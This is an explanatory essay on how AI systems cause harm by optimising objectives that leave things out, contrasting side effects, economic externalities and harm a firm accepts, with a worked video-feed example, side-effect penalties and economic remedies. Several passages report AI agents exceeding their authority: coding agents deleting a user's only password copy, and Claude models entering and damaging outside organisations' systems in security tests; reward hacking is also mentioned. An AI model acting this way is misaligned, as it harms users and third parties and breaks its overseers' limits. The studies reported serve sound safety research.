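# Negative side effects, economic externalities and harms that a deploying firm intends or accepts

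## Background: objectives, the parties affected and one worked example

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue a numerical target, and some of the harm they do comes from pursuing it rather than from a malfunction. Three alternative concepts are used to describe such harm. A negative side effect is a harmful change that a system causes in pursuing its target and that the target does not penalise. An externality, a term from economics, is a cost or benefit to people who never agreed to the activity and who are not paid for the cost or made to pay for the benefit. Intended or accepted harm is harm that the firm running the system either seeks, or foresees and allows to continue.

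These concepts overlap, and people often use one name where another would fit better. For example, a video feed might make its viewers' politics more hostile. An engineer may call the hostility a side effect, an economist may call it an externality, and a court may ask what the company's managers knew. All three may be right, but they would respond differently.

### Objectives and what it means to optimise one

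An objective is the quantity that designers build or train a system to maximise, such as reward, watch time or profit. Optimising an objective means choosing the available option with the highest score. Anything not included in the score has no weight in the choice, however much it matters to somebody, so a very small difference in score is enough to decide between options that differ enormously in other respects.

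Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI that makes the idea most explicit. A program, called the agent, observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Through many repetitions the agent learns which actions bring the most reward over time. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, states the goal as choosing a policy (a rule that maps states to actions) so as to maximise the sum of expected rewards:

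V(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here s₀ is the starting state, a₀ the first action, R the reward function, T the last step, and E the average over everything that might happen under the policy.

Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) has a simple example in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. An office robot collects empty drinks cans. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. From these rewards it can learn when to search, when to wait for someone to bring a can, and when to recharge. The rewards don't account for the people in the office, so a robot that trips them up scores as well as one that doesn't. Sutton and Barto remark that a designer might also want to give negative reward when the robot bumps into things or when somebody yells at it. They also warn against rewarding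 the wrong thing, since a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

Commercial feeds have similar objectives, though not all of them use reinforcement learning. Twitter once published its core ranking formula, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains it. For each post, trained models predict the probability that the user will engage with it in each of several ways. The program multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds the results, and posts with higher totals appear higher in the feed.

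A more recent design does use reinforcement learning. It runs on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app that, together with its Lite version, has 400 million daily users. The OneRec Team's *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the reward. When a user watches a video, the system compares the playing time with the same user's record for videos of similar length. A video in the top quarter of these scores gets a reward of +1, one that the user marks with explicit negative feedback, such as a "dislike", gets −1, and every other video gets 0. The engineers chose playing time because it is their most plentiful signal and because it tracks the measures they care about most, such as the time people spend in the app. Compared with its predecessor, the new system increased that time by 0.467% on the main app and 0.741% on the Lite version.

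The viewer's opinion affects this reward only weakly, through dislikes. A viewer who regrets an hour of videos but didn't dislike any of them has sent only positive signals. The reward does not include effects on anyone else.

### The parties

The party that sets a system's objective, and whose goals the system is meant to serve, is usually called the principal. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) defines it as "the user, system designer, or company on whose behalf the agent acts". This definition is convenient for a mathematical model, but it groups together parties whose interests can conflict. For a commercial product, the principal is usually the deploying firm, the company that puts the system to use and sets its objective, though users may well benefit from the product too.

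A counterparty is someone who deals with the firm directly, such as a platform user, a customer or a tenant. A third party is someone affected who is neither the firm nor a counterparty to the dealing that causes the harm. The same person can play both roles in different dealings. A user of a social network is a counterparty for her own feed, but if her neighbour's feed turns the neighbour against her, she is a third party to that harm.

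In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) make a related distinction between two standards for an AI system. A system meets the standard of direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on other people. Social alignment takes into account the welfare of everyone the system affects. A feed can meet the first standard perfectly and fail the second. They complain, with some justification, that writers on AI alignment often speak of "our" goals without saying who "we" are.

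### The baseline

Any claim of harm also needs a baseline, the state of affairs with which one compares what happened. On the most widely accepted philosophical account, an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula:

expected harm = E[ max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility) ]

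The "max" means that only losses count, so a gain in one case cannot cancel a loss in another.

The leading example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments therefore have the same 80% survival rate. But the first kills nobody, and half of the patients killed by the second would have recovered without treatment. With "no treatment" as the default and survival as the measure of utility, the expected harm is 0 for the first treatment and 0.1 for the second.

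The default need not be doing nothing. Richens and colleagues suggest comparing a medicine with a placebo, and a negligent decision with standard clinical practice. Philosophers dispute this account, and *Quantifying Harm* (2022) describes its counterexamples as seemingly fatal, though Richens and colleagues think a proper causal analysis can deal with them. Yet *Quantifying Harm* also requires an outcome worse than some default level of utility, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm of an AI's decision relative to a baseline decision. All these definitions rely on a comparison, and the dispute is over how to make it.

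### A video feed with two rankings

Suppose a video platform can order its feed by ranking A or ranking B. The invented figures below give the value of each ranking in dollars per user per week, relative to having no feed. The non-users are third parties, such as people who never open the app but have to live with the political hostility it produces.

| | Firm | User | Non-users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
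| Ranking A | 10 | 8 | 0 | 18 |
| Ranking B | 13 | 4 | −5 | 12 |

The firm's objective includes only the firm's column, so the system picks B, which gives the firm 13 instead of 10. The firm gains 3, the user loses 4, non-users lose 5, and the total falls by 6.

Whether ranking B harms the user depends on the baseline. B leaves her 4 better off than no feed but 4 worse off than ranking A. Anyone who says that B harms users is therefore assuming that A is the right comparison, and a firm that wants to defend B will prefer to compare it with no feed. Non-users lose 5 on either comparison, so the claim that B harms them does not depend on the baseline.

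Ranking B earns more because it gets people to watch longer than they want to, even though nobody forces them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest who has emptied the bowl may love crisps, or may hope the host will move it somewhere else. A host who looks only at the empty bowl will refill it in both cases.

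The model splits the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2". Each video appeals to system 1 with some probability p, and when it does, the user goes on to the next video without deciding anything. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. After each video there is a probability q that system 2 still has something to gain from the session. If p were zero, longer sessions would indicate a higher q and so a happier user. With p above zero, sessions can also lengthen because system 1 keeps the user watching more often, which can leave the user worse off. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell which has happened.

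System 2 also decides whether to open the app, which limits how bad a platform can make the user's visits. If they become bad enough on average, she quits, possibly after a long period of rising use. In the table, she gets 4 under ranking B. This is half of what she could have had, but it is above zero, so she keeps coming back.

The gap between what people watch and what they say they want appears in real feeds. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adult social media users put together feeds to match their stated preferences. These feeds differed from an engagement-maximising feed even more than a randomly ordered feed did. Money is also at stake. When Meta tried feeds closer to chronological order in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, according to *Bonsai* (2025).

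The pattern in the table is not a general rule. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised ranking brought consumers substantial but uneven gains over a plain bestseller list. A ranking that is better for society also does not always reduce the time people spend on a platform. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to a platform's own ranking or to one of five alternatives, which used a browser extension to reorder, replace or add posts. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 US election. Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties slightly, by about 0.03 standard deviations. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32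 on X. The alternatives had no detectable effect on users' well-being, and reports of negative experiences increased. It is therefore unclear how often real platforms face a choice like the one in the table, and the answer may differ between platforms.

### Why the name matters

Each of the three names suggests a remedy. If ranking B's harm is a side effect, the natural remedy is a better objective. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, treat side effects as a type of accident, in which a system produces something harmful that its designer neither intended nor expected. They suggest that the designer's stated objective should have been closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". In the example, almost any such correction puts A ahead of B. Adding the user's column to the objective gives A 18 and B 17. Adding the non-users'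 column instead gives A 10 and B 8.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a feed much like this one. Their designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designer puts only the first two attributes into the objective. As the system optimises, the designer's overall utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly, because gains on those two attributes come at the expense of the other two. The designer values all four, so the omission is a mistake by the designer's own standards, and the designer would welcome a correction.

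The firm in the table may have made no mistake. If it cares only about its own column, its objective is complete, and adopting one that favoured A would cost it 3 per user per week. The harm to others is then an externality, and the usual remedies change what the firm stands to gain or what it may do. A tax of 5 on ranking B, equal to the non-users' loss, would leave the firm with 8 and make A more profitable. A rule could require A outright. In principle, the parties could also bargain, since the firm would give up B for any payment above 3 and the people who lose by B would together be willing to pay up to 9, but millions of people may be unable to organise such a payment.

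If the firm intended the harm, or knew of it and let it continue, its conduct looks more like wrongdoing, and the remedies are liability or prohibition. Even if the firm had to compensate only users, at 4 each, its return on B would fall from 13 to 9, which is less than it earns from A. On these numbers, every remedy leads to ranking A. The remedies differ in who has to act and whether the firm has any reason to cooperate.

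The same harm from the same model can be classed as a side effect or an externality, depending on how the developer responds to it. Korinek and Balwit give two versions of a story in which a developer called Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, and the model increases political polarisation. In one version, Mark is dismayed to find this out. Korinek and Balwit class that as a failure of direct alignment, in which an excessively narrow goal has unexpected side effects. In the other, Mark finds out and does not change course, which they class as a failure of social alignment that imposes large externalities on society. They look mainly to more robust implementation to address direct alignment, and to governance to address social alignment.

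Mislabeling a harm can therefore lead to the wrong remedy. If people call a profitable and well-understood harm a side effect, they are in practice waiting for the firm to fix something it does not consider a problem. Conversely, a firm that failed to notice a harm may need information more than a penalty. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), observes that a common failure is to omit from the objective something "that you do actually care about", but this does not describe a harm that the deploying firm does not care about.

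These notions raise the question of which well-documented harms from social media platforms and pricing algorithms fit which notion. They also raise the question of whether "side effect" is the wrong name for a harm when the system works as designed, meaning that it achieves its owner's intended objective without malfunction.

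## Negative side effects in reinforcement learning

### The box and the vase

Later work on negative side effects usually starts from Amodei and colleagues' definition. In their definition, a designer who writes an objective that focuses on only one task in a large environment "implicitly expresses indifference" to the rest of the environment, including things that it would be harmful to change.

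Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot gets reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer could add a negative reward for breaking the vase, but the robot could also scratch the walls or short out electrical sockets, and nobody can list every possible disruption in advance. Amodei and colleagues think the problem deserves a general solution because a painting robot and a cleaning robot should avoid knocking over much the same furniture. They also expect side effects to be bad on average, since people have often already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

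"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents, the wider class of unexpected harms that includes side effects, by their source: a faulty objective, the difficulty of checking the system's behaviour often enough, or a fault in what the system learned, for instance from poor training data. Side effects and reward hacking both come from a faulty objective. In reward hacking, a system scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, as when a cleaning robot disables its own vision so that it finds no mess. A system that causes a side effect may still complete its task, as when a robot moves a box but breaks a vase on the way.

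Amodei and colleagues note that maximising a wrong objective leads to harmful results even with perfect learning and infinite data.

### Why an optimiser sacrifices what its objective omits

Write the state of the environment as s = (x, y), where x stands for the features that the reward depends on and y for all the others. The system chooses the feasible state with the highest R(x). Suppose the designer's real utility is R(x) + V(y), and compare two feasible states:

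R(x₂) = R(x₁) + ε, with ε > 0, while V(y₂) is far below V(y₁)

The system chooses the second state for any positive ε, no matter how much V drops. Suppose the robot earns 1 for delivering the box, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.99. The straight path, which breaks the vase, takes 10 steps and is worth 0.904. A detour around the vase takes 12 steps and is worth 0.886. The difference of 0.018 is enough to make the robot take the straight path, however valuable the vase is.

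Indifference causes harm only where x and y compete. A robot with no reason to go near the vase will probably leave it alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argue that we should expect competition because resources are limited. In their model, the state has L attributes, and the designer's utility U is continuous and strictly increasing in each of them. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost C is also continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute, and no attribute can fall below its lower bound. The system receives a proxy objective that is continuous and strictly increasing in only J of the attributes, with J < L. It then moves through feasible states until the proxy reaches its maximum or gets arbitrarily close to it.

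Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a state, every omitted attribute has fallen to its lower bound. If an omitted attribute were still above its bound, lowering it slightly would free resources that the system could spend on an attribute the proxy counts. The proxy would then rise, so the system would not yet have reached the maximum.

This may be tolerable, depending on the lower bound. The second theorem states when it is disastrous. It assumes that for every utility level u, the states with C(s) ≤ 0 and utility of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than u. Under this assumption, for any level u, any proxy of the kind described and any omitted attribute, if that attribute's lower bound is low enough, optimising the proxy eventually brings the designer's utility down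 to u or below. Without the assumption, this guarantee fails for some proxy.

The theorem is weaker than it may first appear. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by Neth, gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. Utility is x + y, neither attribute can be negative, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. A system that maximises happiness alone ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0, with a utility of about 4.25. This is a fall from 6 if the system started at (3, 3), but a rise from 4 if it started at (2, 2), because beauty could not go below zero. The compactness assumption holds in both cases. Neth also objects that the assumption rules out every utility function with a lower bound, although a bad proxy can surely do harm even when utility has one.

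Neth's replacement, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted attribute starts above its minimum and that every feasible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the starting state. If this holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than they were at the start. This is still a long-run result, with no estimate of how soon the damage comes.

Actual Balance applies well to the vase example because the vase is intact at the start and no gain in delivery time would compensate most owners for losing it. Actual Balance is also relevant to the example of the video feed with two rankings. The user can limit her losses by quitting, but non-users have nothing to quit, so nothing comparable limits their losses.

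Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the system keeps every omitted attribute at its starting value, each gain on a suitably chosen proxy is an equal gain in the designer's utility. But nobody can list all the omitted attributes, so researchers tried to approximate this condition by penalising change in general.

### Penalising change relative to a baseline

Most of this work dates from 2016 to 2021 and used small simulated worlds. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

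r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for the task, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. They prefer a penalty to a ban because some tasks require irreversible changes, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable β, the large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the small reward for a shorter path does not outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase.

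The simplest baseline is the starting state, but it gives the agent a reason to prevent changes that the agent doesn't cause. In one test world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. Eating the sushi would make the starting state unreachable, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

The inaction baseline removes that incentive by comparing the actual state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent isn't penalized when they do. But suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase from the belt before it falls off the end and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent can collect its reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt to bring the world closer to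 the baseline, which is called offsetting.

The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped its latest action. The agent is penalised once for each change, when it makes it, so it gains nothing by later undoing a good change such as a rescue. However, if the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands the breakage is part of the baseline, so the agent avoids the penalty. Researchers therefore simulate the future with and without the action and penalise the difference.

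The measure of deviation can create bad incentives too. An early measure was the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. Once an agent has done anything irreversible this penalty is at its maximum, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability avoids this by counting how many options the agent has closed off:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = average over all states s of max(0, R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s))

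R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can reach state s from state x. In a test world where a box blocks the agent's way, pushing the box into a corner makes many more states unreachable than pushing it aside, so the agent receives a larger penalty.

Attainable utility preservation measures side effects by changes in the goals an agent can achieve, rather than the states it can reach. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) penalise each action by the average amount it changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing. They tested the method in SafeLife, a game in which an agent moves through a grid of living cells and can destroy green patterns that its reward ignores. A single automatically generated auxiliary goal was enough to reduce side effects. On a task with randomly appearing cells, the agent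 earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects of an agent trained without the penalty. On another task, the penalty removed only about a quarter of the side effects. With a heavy enough penalty, the agent stopped moving entirely.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, argue that side effects matter because they can get in the way of future tasks. If an agent breaks a vase, for example, somebody may later want to put flowers in it. They therefore give the agent extra reward for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks. On its own, this reward would lead the agent to take food away from a person in case a future task needed it. To prevent this, they compare the agent with an imaginary one that follows a default policy, such as doing nothing, and count only the tasks that both could complete. They prove that this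 removes the incentive to interfere when the environment is deterministic, meaning that each action has only one possible result.

The same paper argues against the stepwise baseline. In its example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise penalty penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it later closes the door, so it has no reason to close it. A baseline that runs from the beginning gives it one. But closing the door has the same structure as returning the rescued vase to the belt, since in both cases the agent undoes a consequence of its own action. People want the agent to close the door but not to return the vase because they know that rescuing the vase was the point of the task, which a baseline alone does not specify.

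### The penalty applied to the video feed

The platform in the running example earns 10 from ranking A and 13 from ranking B. Take A as the baseline, and let the deviation be the total loss to everyone other than the firm. Moving from A to B costs the user 4 and non-users 5, so the deviation is 9. The penalised score of B is 13 − 9β, and A still scores 10. A scores higher than B once β exceeds one third, and the firm then earns 3 less per user per week than it would from B.

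The result depends on choices the designer must make because the formula does not specify them. The table also includes the option for the system to show no feed, and compares a penalty on losses with a penalty on any change in other people's position.

| Baseline and penalty | Ranking A | Ranking B | No feed | Choice as β rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, losses only | 10 | 13 − 9β | −8β | B, then A above 0.33 |
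| No feed, losses only | 10 | 13 − 5β | 0 | B, then A above 0.6 |
| No feed, any change | 10 − 8β | 13 − 9β | 0 | B, then no feed above 1.44 |

In the last row, no value of β leads to ranking A. The penalty counts the user's gain of 8 as a disturbance, so the system shows the harmful feed until the penalty is heavy enough to make it show nothing, like the agent that stopped moving.

The calculation also assumes that somebody has measured the losses. Reachability measures were meant to avoid this by counting the options open to an agent, but it is hard to see how they would capture a neighbour becoming more hostile. Counting other people's losses directly is closer to what Amodei and colleagues say they really want, which is to avoid negative externalities. It also makes the choice of β explicit, and a firm that cares only about its own gains and losses would choose zero.

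### Side effects of language-model agents

Today's agents are mostly language models that receive a request in words and carry it out with tools such as email or a command line. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied these agents' side effects when evaluating a finished system, not when training it. Researchers have also changed the baseline, usually comparing what the agent did with what the user authorised rather than with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

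*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines collateral damage as the changes an agent makes that the user did not authorise, apart from a few bookkeeping changes. Its benchmark has 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For example, an agent asked to move one meeting in a series might also cancel the whole series. Eleven models attempted each task once, and they caused collateral damage in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. About half of the damaging runs had effects visible outside the user's organisation.

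Many of the violations in those figures came from ambiguous requests, where the benchmark counts any action before a clarifying question as damage. Without the ambiguous tasks, the violation rate among successful runs falls to 4.1%. The benchmark also measures whether the agent stayed within its authority, so it counts an unauthorised comment on a ticket even if the comment hurt nobody. The models tested, which include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer the newest.

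Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, come closest to directly testing what happens when an objective leaves something out. They gave coding agents two versions of each harmless request, identical except that one included a passage stating what the agent had permission to touch. The agent product Claude Code exceeded its authority in 17.1% of the paired scenarios without the passage and 0.0% with it. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and the only copy of the passwords for a live system, and several agents deleted both.

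The result supports the idea that omission causes side effects, but the agents still respected the unstated boundary in most runs, presumably because their training had taught them something about what users normally want. A pure optimiser would have crossed it whenever doing so helped. The rates also depended on the software around the model. Qu and colleagues found rates of 0.2% to 4.5% in a product that asks before continuing, and 5.4% to 27.7% in more permissive ones. *SNARE* (2026) reports overeager behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 runs, but it adapted its scenarios to provoke such behaviour, so this is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use.

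New benchmarks still distinguish avoidable side effects from those the task requires. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) counts an outcome as unintended only if the user did not explicitly ask for it, it violates a normal expectation, and a careful, competent agent could have completed the task without it.

Penalties for side effects are still used, in a narrower form. *RLVP* (2026) trains agents with a reward for the outcome and a separate penalty for harmful steps along the way. In one comparison, the penalty cut harmful actions to about a sixth, although the small model tested rarely completed the task with or without it. The penalty applies when an agent breaks an explicit rule, such as a requirement to read a record before changing it. Such rules are easier to check than a general measure of impact, but somebody has to anticipate the harms and write the rules. Reducing side effects can also still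 mean completing fewer tasks. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a policy of asking for confirmation reduced collateral damage by 52% to 71% in three models, but lowered the share of tasks completed by 13 to 17 percentage points.

### A case in which agents damaged outsiders' systems

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models had entered the real computer systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic added a fourth incident in a fuller assessment that September. In each test, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In one incident, a model deleted a real company's records.

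Much of this matches the definition. The task was to find the information, and the instructions didn't specify which systems were in scope, so the condition of outsiders' systems was an omitted variable. The models changed it, which would not have happened if they had done nothing. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, and it describes one of the faults as recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task". The developer did not want any of this to happen.

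Omission is only part of the explanation, because stating the missing constraint reduces harmful actions but does not eliminate them. Anthropic replayed parts of one incident with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, in 40% when it came three turns earlier, and in none without a reminder. Anthropic also built a simulated test that could be solved only by going outside a stated scope. The same model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%.

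False beliefs are another possible cause. In July Anthropic thought the models had attacked real systems because they mistook the systems for part of a simulation. Under Amodei and colleagues' scheme, the fault would then lie in the models' beliefs, not their objective. By September Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. One model recognised that its target was a real company and assumed without checking that attacking it was allowed.

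"Objective" is also ambiguous here, since it can mean the instructions for the test or the reward used to train the model. The incidents are side effects relative to the instructions, which clearly did not cover outsiders. They are plausibly side effects relative to the training reward too, but this is a guess, because Anthropic looked for a root cause in training and did not find a definitive one.

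### What the definition requires and what it leaves open

A negative side effect requires a variable that the objective omits and a harmful change to that variable that the agent causes. The first condition excludes blunders. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, includes an agent that tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because "~" stands for that directory on many systems. This is better described as a blunder because a more competent agent with the same objective would not have done it, whereas a more competent robot would still break the vase. The second condition excludes anything that would have happened without the agent, such as the person eating the sushi.

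Under this definition, a negative side effect can harm anyone. The vase may belong to the robot's owner, the deleted passwords belonged to the user who asked for the tidy-up, and the security tests harmed strangers. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that minimises travel time and splashes pedestrians as it drives through puddles. In the video feed example, the user's loss of 4 and the non-users' loss of 5 are side effects in the same sense.

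The mechanism also does not depend on whether anyone foresaw the harm. A system that maximises R(x) makes the same choice whether its designer never thought about y or considered it and left it out. Amodei and colleagues class side effects as accidents, which implies that they are unexpected, but it is disputed whether the definition requires this. Saisubramanian and colleagues focus on side effects that people discover after deployment, but they still use the term when users learn of an unavoidable side effect and decide to accept the system as it is.

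## Externalities, and how they differ from side effects

The system's objective determines whether a harm is a side effect, while whether it is an externality depends on who bears the harm and whether they agreed to it. Economists have argued for a century about how to define externalities, and AI researchers who borrow the term often define it differently.

### The gap between private and social cost

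The idea goes back to the British economist Arthur Pigou, who distinguishes in *The Economics of Welfare* between what an investor gains from an investment (its private net product) and what everyone gains, including the investor (its social net product). Investors mostly consider their own gain, so they invest too much or too little when it differs from the total gain.

One source of the gap is that person A, while providing a paid service to person B, also helps or harms other people, and it isn't practical to charge those who benefit or make A compensate those who are harmed. For example, factory smoke dirties other people's washing, a lighthouse guides ships that pay no toll, and a landholder who preserves game lets rabbits overrun the neighbouring farm. Pigou makes an exception to the last example when one neighbour is the other's landlord. They can then adjust the rent to allow for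 the rabbits, so the damage is no longer an uncharged cost, even though it is just as great.

In the video feed example, the firm's gain from ranking B differs from the change in the total by 9. Non-users bear 5 of this, which is Pigou's case. The user bears the other 4, but she deals with the firm directly, so in Pigou's scheme she is person B, not one of the bystanders.

A later definition drops the roles of A and B. In *Theory of externalities*, Cornes and Sandler (1996) quote the economist James Meade, who defines a harmful externality as an event that inflicts appreciable damage on people who were "not fully consenting parties" to the decisions behind it. They remark that this includes situations other writers prefer to call by another name. The word "fully" might extend the definition to a customer who agreed because of a lie.

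The mathematical version is narrower. Berta (2017), in *On the definition of externality as a missing market*, traces it to the economist Kenneth Arrow, and a general form is

uᵢ = uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ)

Here uᵢ is person i's utility, xᵢ is what i chooses, and x₋ᵢ is what everyone else chooses. In an ideal market, other people's choices affect i only through prices, so x₋ᵢ would not appear in uᵢ. An externality exists when x₋ᵢ does appear and has no price. Arrow described this as a missing market. For example, non-users of the video platform cannot sell the platform permission to make their neighbours more hostile, because no market for that permission exists. Berta suggests calling people affected by an externality "externality takers", because they cannot choose the amount they receive.

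### A corrective charge on ranking B

Pigou's best-known remedy is for the state to tax activities that impose uncharged costs and subsidise those that bring unpaid benefits. His examples include the British petrol duty and vehicle licence tax, which drivers paid and the government spent on roads. He thought that two parties could not correct this kind of harm by rewriting their contract, because the harm falls on somebody outside it.

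The tax of 5 on ranking B in the running example is large enough to make the firm switch to A. A charge that matches a smaller harm to non-users may not be:

| Non-users' loss under B, and the charge | Firm's return on B after the charge | Firm's choice | Total under B | Total under A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | A | 12 | 18 |
| 2 | 11 | B | 15 | 18 |
| 0 | 13 | B | 17 | 18 |

The firm switches from B to A only if the charge is more than 3, its gain from B. A has the higher total in every row, even where non-users lose nothing, because the user's loss of 4 is larger than the firm's gain. A charge for the external cost leaves out the user's loss. In the middle row, a charge of 6 would cover the losses to both the user and non-users and make the firm switch, but the regulator would be charging for harm to a willing customer, which needs a separate justification.

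The totals include the tax revenue. In the middle row the firm keeps 11 and the state collects 2, and non-users receive none of the revenue unless the state passes it on. The calculation also assumes that the state knows how large the harm is, which is a strong assumption for factory smoke and a stronger one for political hostility.

### Bargaining, and which externalities are worth correcting

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argues that the problem of harm is reciprocal. If A's factory harms B, restraining A to protect B harms A. He objects that economists had asked how to restrain A, when the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. In one of his cases, a confectioner's machinery disturbs a doctor's work, and protecting that work means producing fewer sweets.

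Coase also argued that the parties can reach an efficient arrangement by bargaining if the costs of bargaining are low enough. Leaving other parties aside, the firm gains 3 from ranking B and the non-users lose 5. If the firm has the right to use B, the non-users can pay it 4 to stop, which leaves each side 1 better off. If the non-users have the right to forbid B, the firm will offer at most 3 for permission, and they will refuse anything below 5. Either way, the result is ranking A, and the assignment of the right affects only whether the non-users have to pay for it.

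Millions of non-users would find it easier to organise such a payment if people contributed willingly. Marciano (2010), in *Why markets do not fail. Buchanan on voluntary cooperation and externalities*, reports that the economist James Buchanan thought they generally would, because people are ready to pay for what they consume and for the costs they impose on others. Richard Musgrave, an economist of public finance, disagreed. He argued that if people were willing to contribute, governments everywhere would not have to use the law to collect taxes. Musgrave seems more likely to be right in this case, because no single contribution would noticeably reduce the hostility the contributor lives with.

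Even a real externality may not be worth removing. Buchanan and Stubblebine (1962), in *Externality*, complained that economists lacked a rigorous definition of the term and proposed one that distinguishes what they called Pareto-relevant externalities from the rest. An externality is Pareto-relevant if some change, allowing for payments between the parties, would make the affected party better off without making the acting party worse off. The economics newsletter Knowledge Problem gives the example of a gardener whose neighbours enjoy the flowers. If a gift of $20 from a neighbour would lead the gardener to plant more, the externality is Pareto-relevant. It is not Pareto-relevant if the gardener has already planted so much that the gift would only transfer money.

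By this test, the non-users' loss of 5 is Pareto-relevant because they would pay up to 5 for a change that costs the firm 3. A loss of 2 would not be Pareto-relevant, since they would pay at most 2 for the same change, but they would still be worse off. The test concerns only efficiency, so it does not settle whether anyone was entitled to impose the loss.

If users joined the bargain, their 4 and the non-users' 2 would together outweigh the firm's 3. But a user who does not notice that she watches too much will not offer anything to stop it.

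### Costs that people impose on themselves

An internality is a harm that people do to themselves and fail to take into account, for example because of weak self-control. When drinking leads to extra spending on police and prisons, that cost is an externality because the public bears it, and Pigou wanted to count it against the returns on producing alcohol. He did not list the drinker's hangover. The hangover is an internality if the drinker would have stopped earlier on reflection, but there is nothing to correct if the drinker considered it beforehand and thought the evening worth it.

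The user's loss of 4 under ranking B is an internality to the extent that she watches longer than she would choose on reflection. If she knows that A would suit her better but stays because no rival offers it, the cause is weak competition. A time limit that she sets for herself may help in the first case, while a competing app is more useful in the second. Neither helps non-users much unless it also reduces the number of hostile posts she sees.

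The firm's role in an internality can also vary. A brewer sells the same beer to people with and without self-control, but a platform that chooses between rankings by watch time will tend to select the one that best exploits lapses in self-control, whether or not any engineer was looking for it.

### Harm that works through prices

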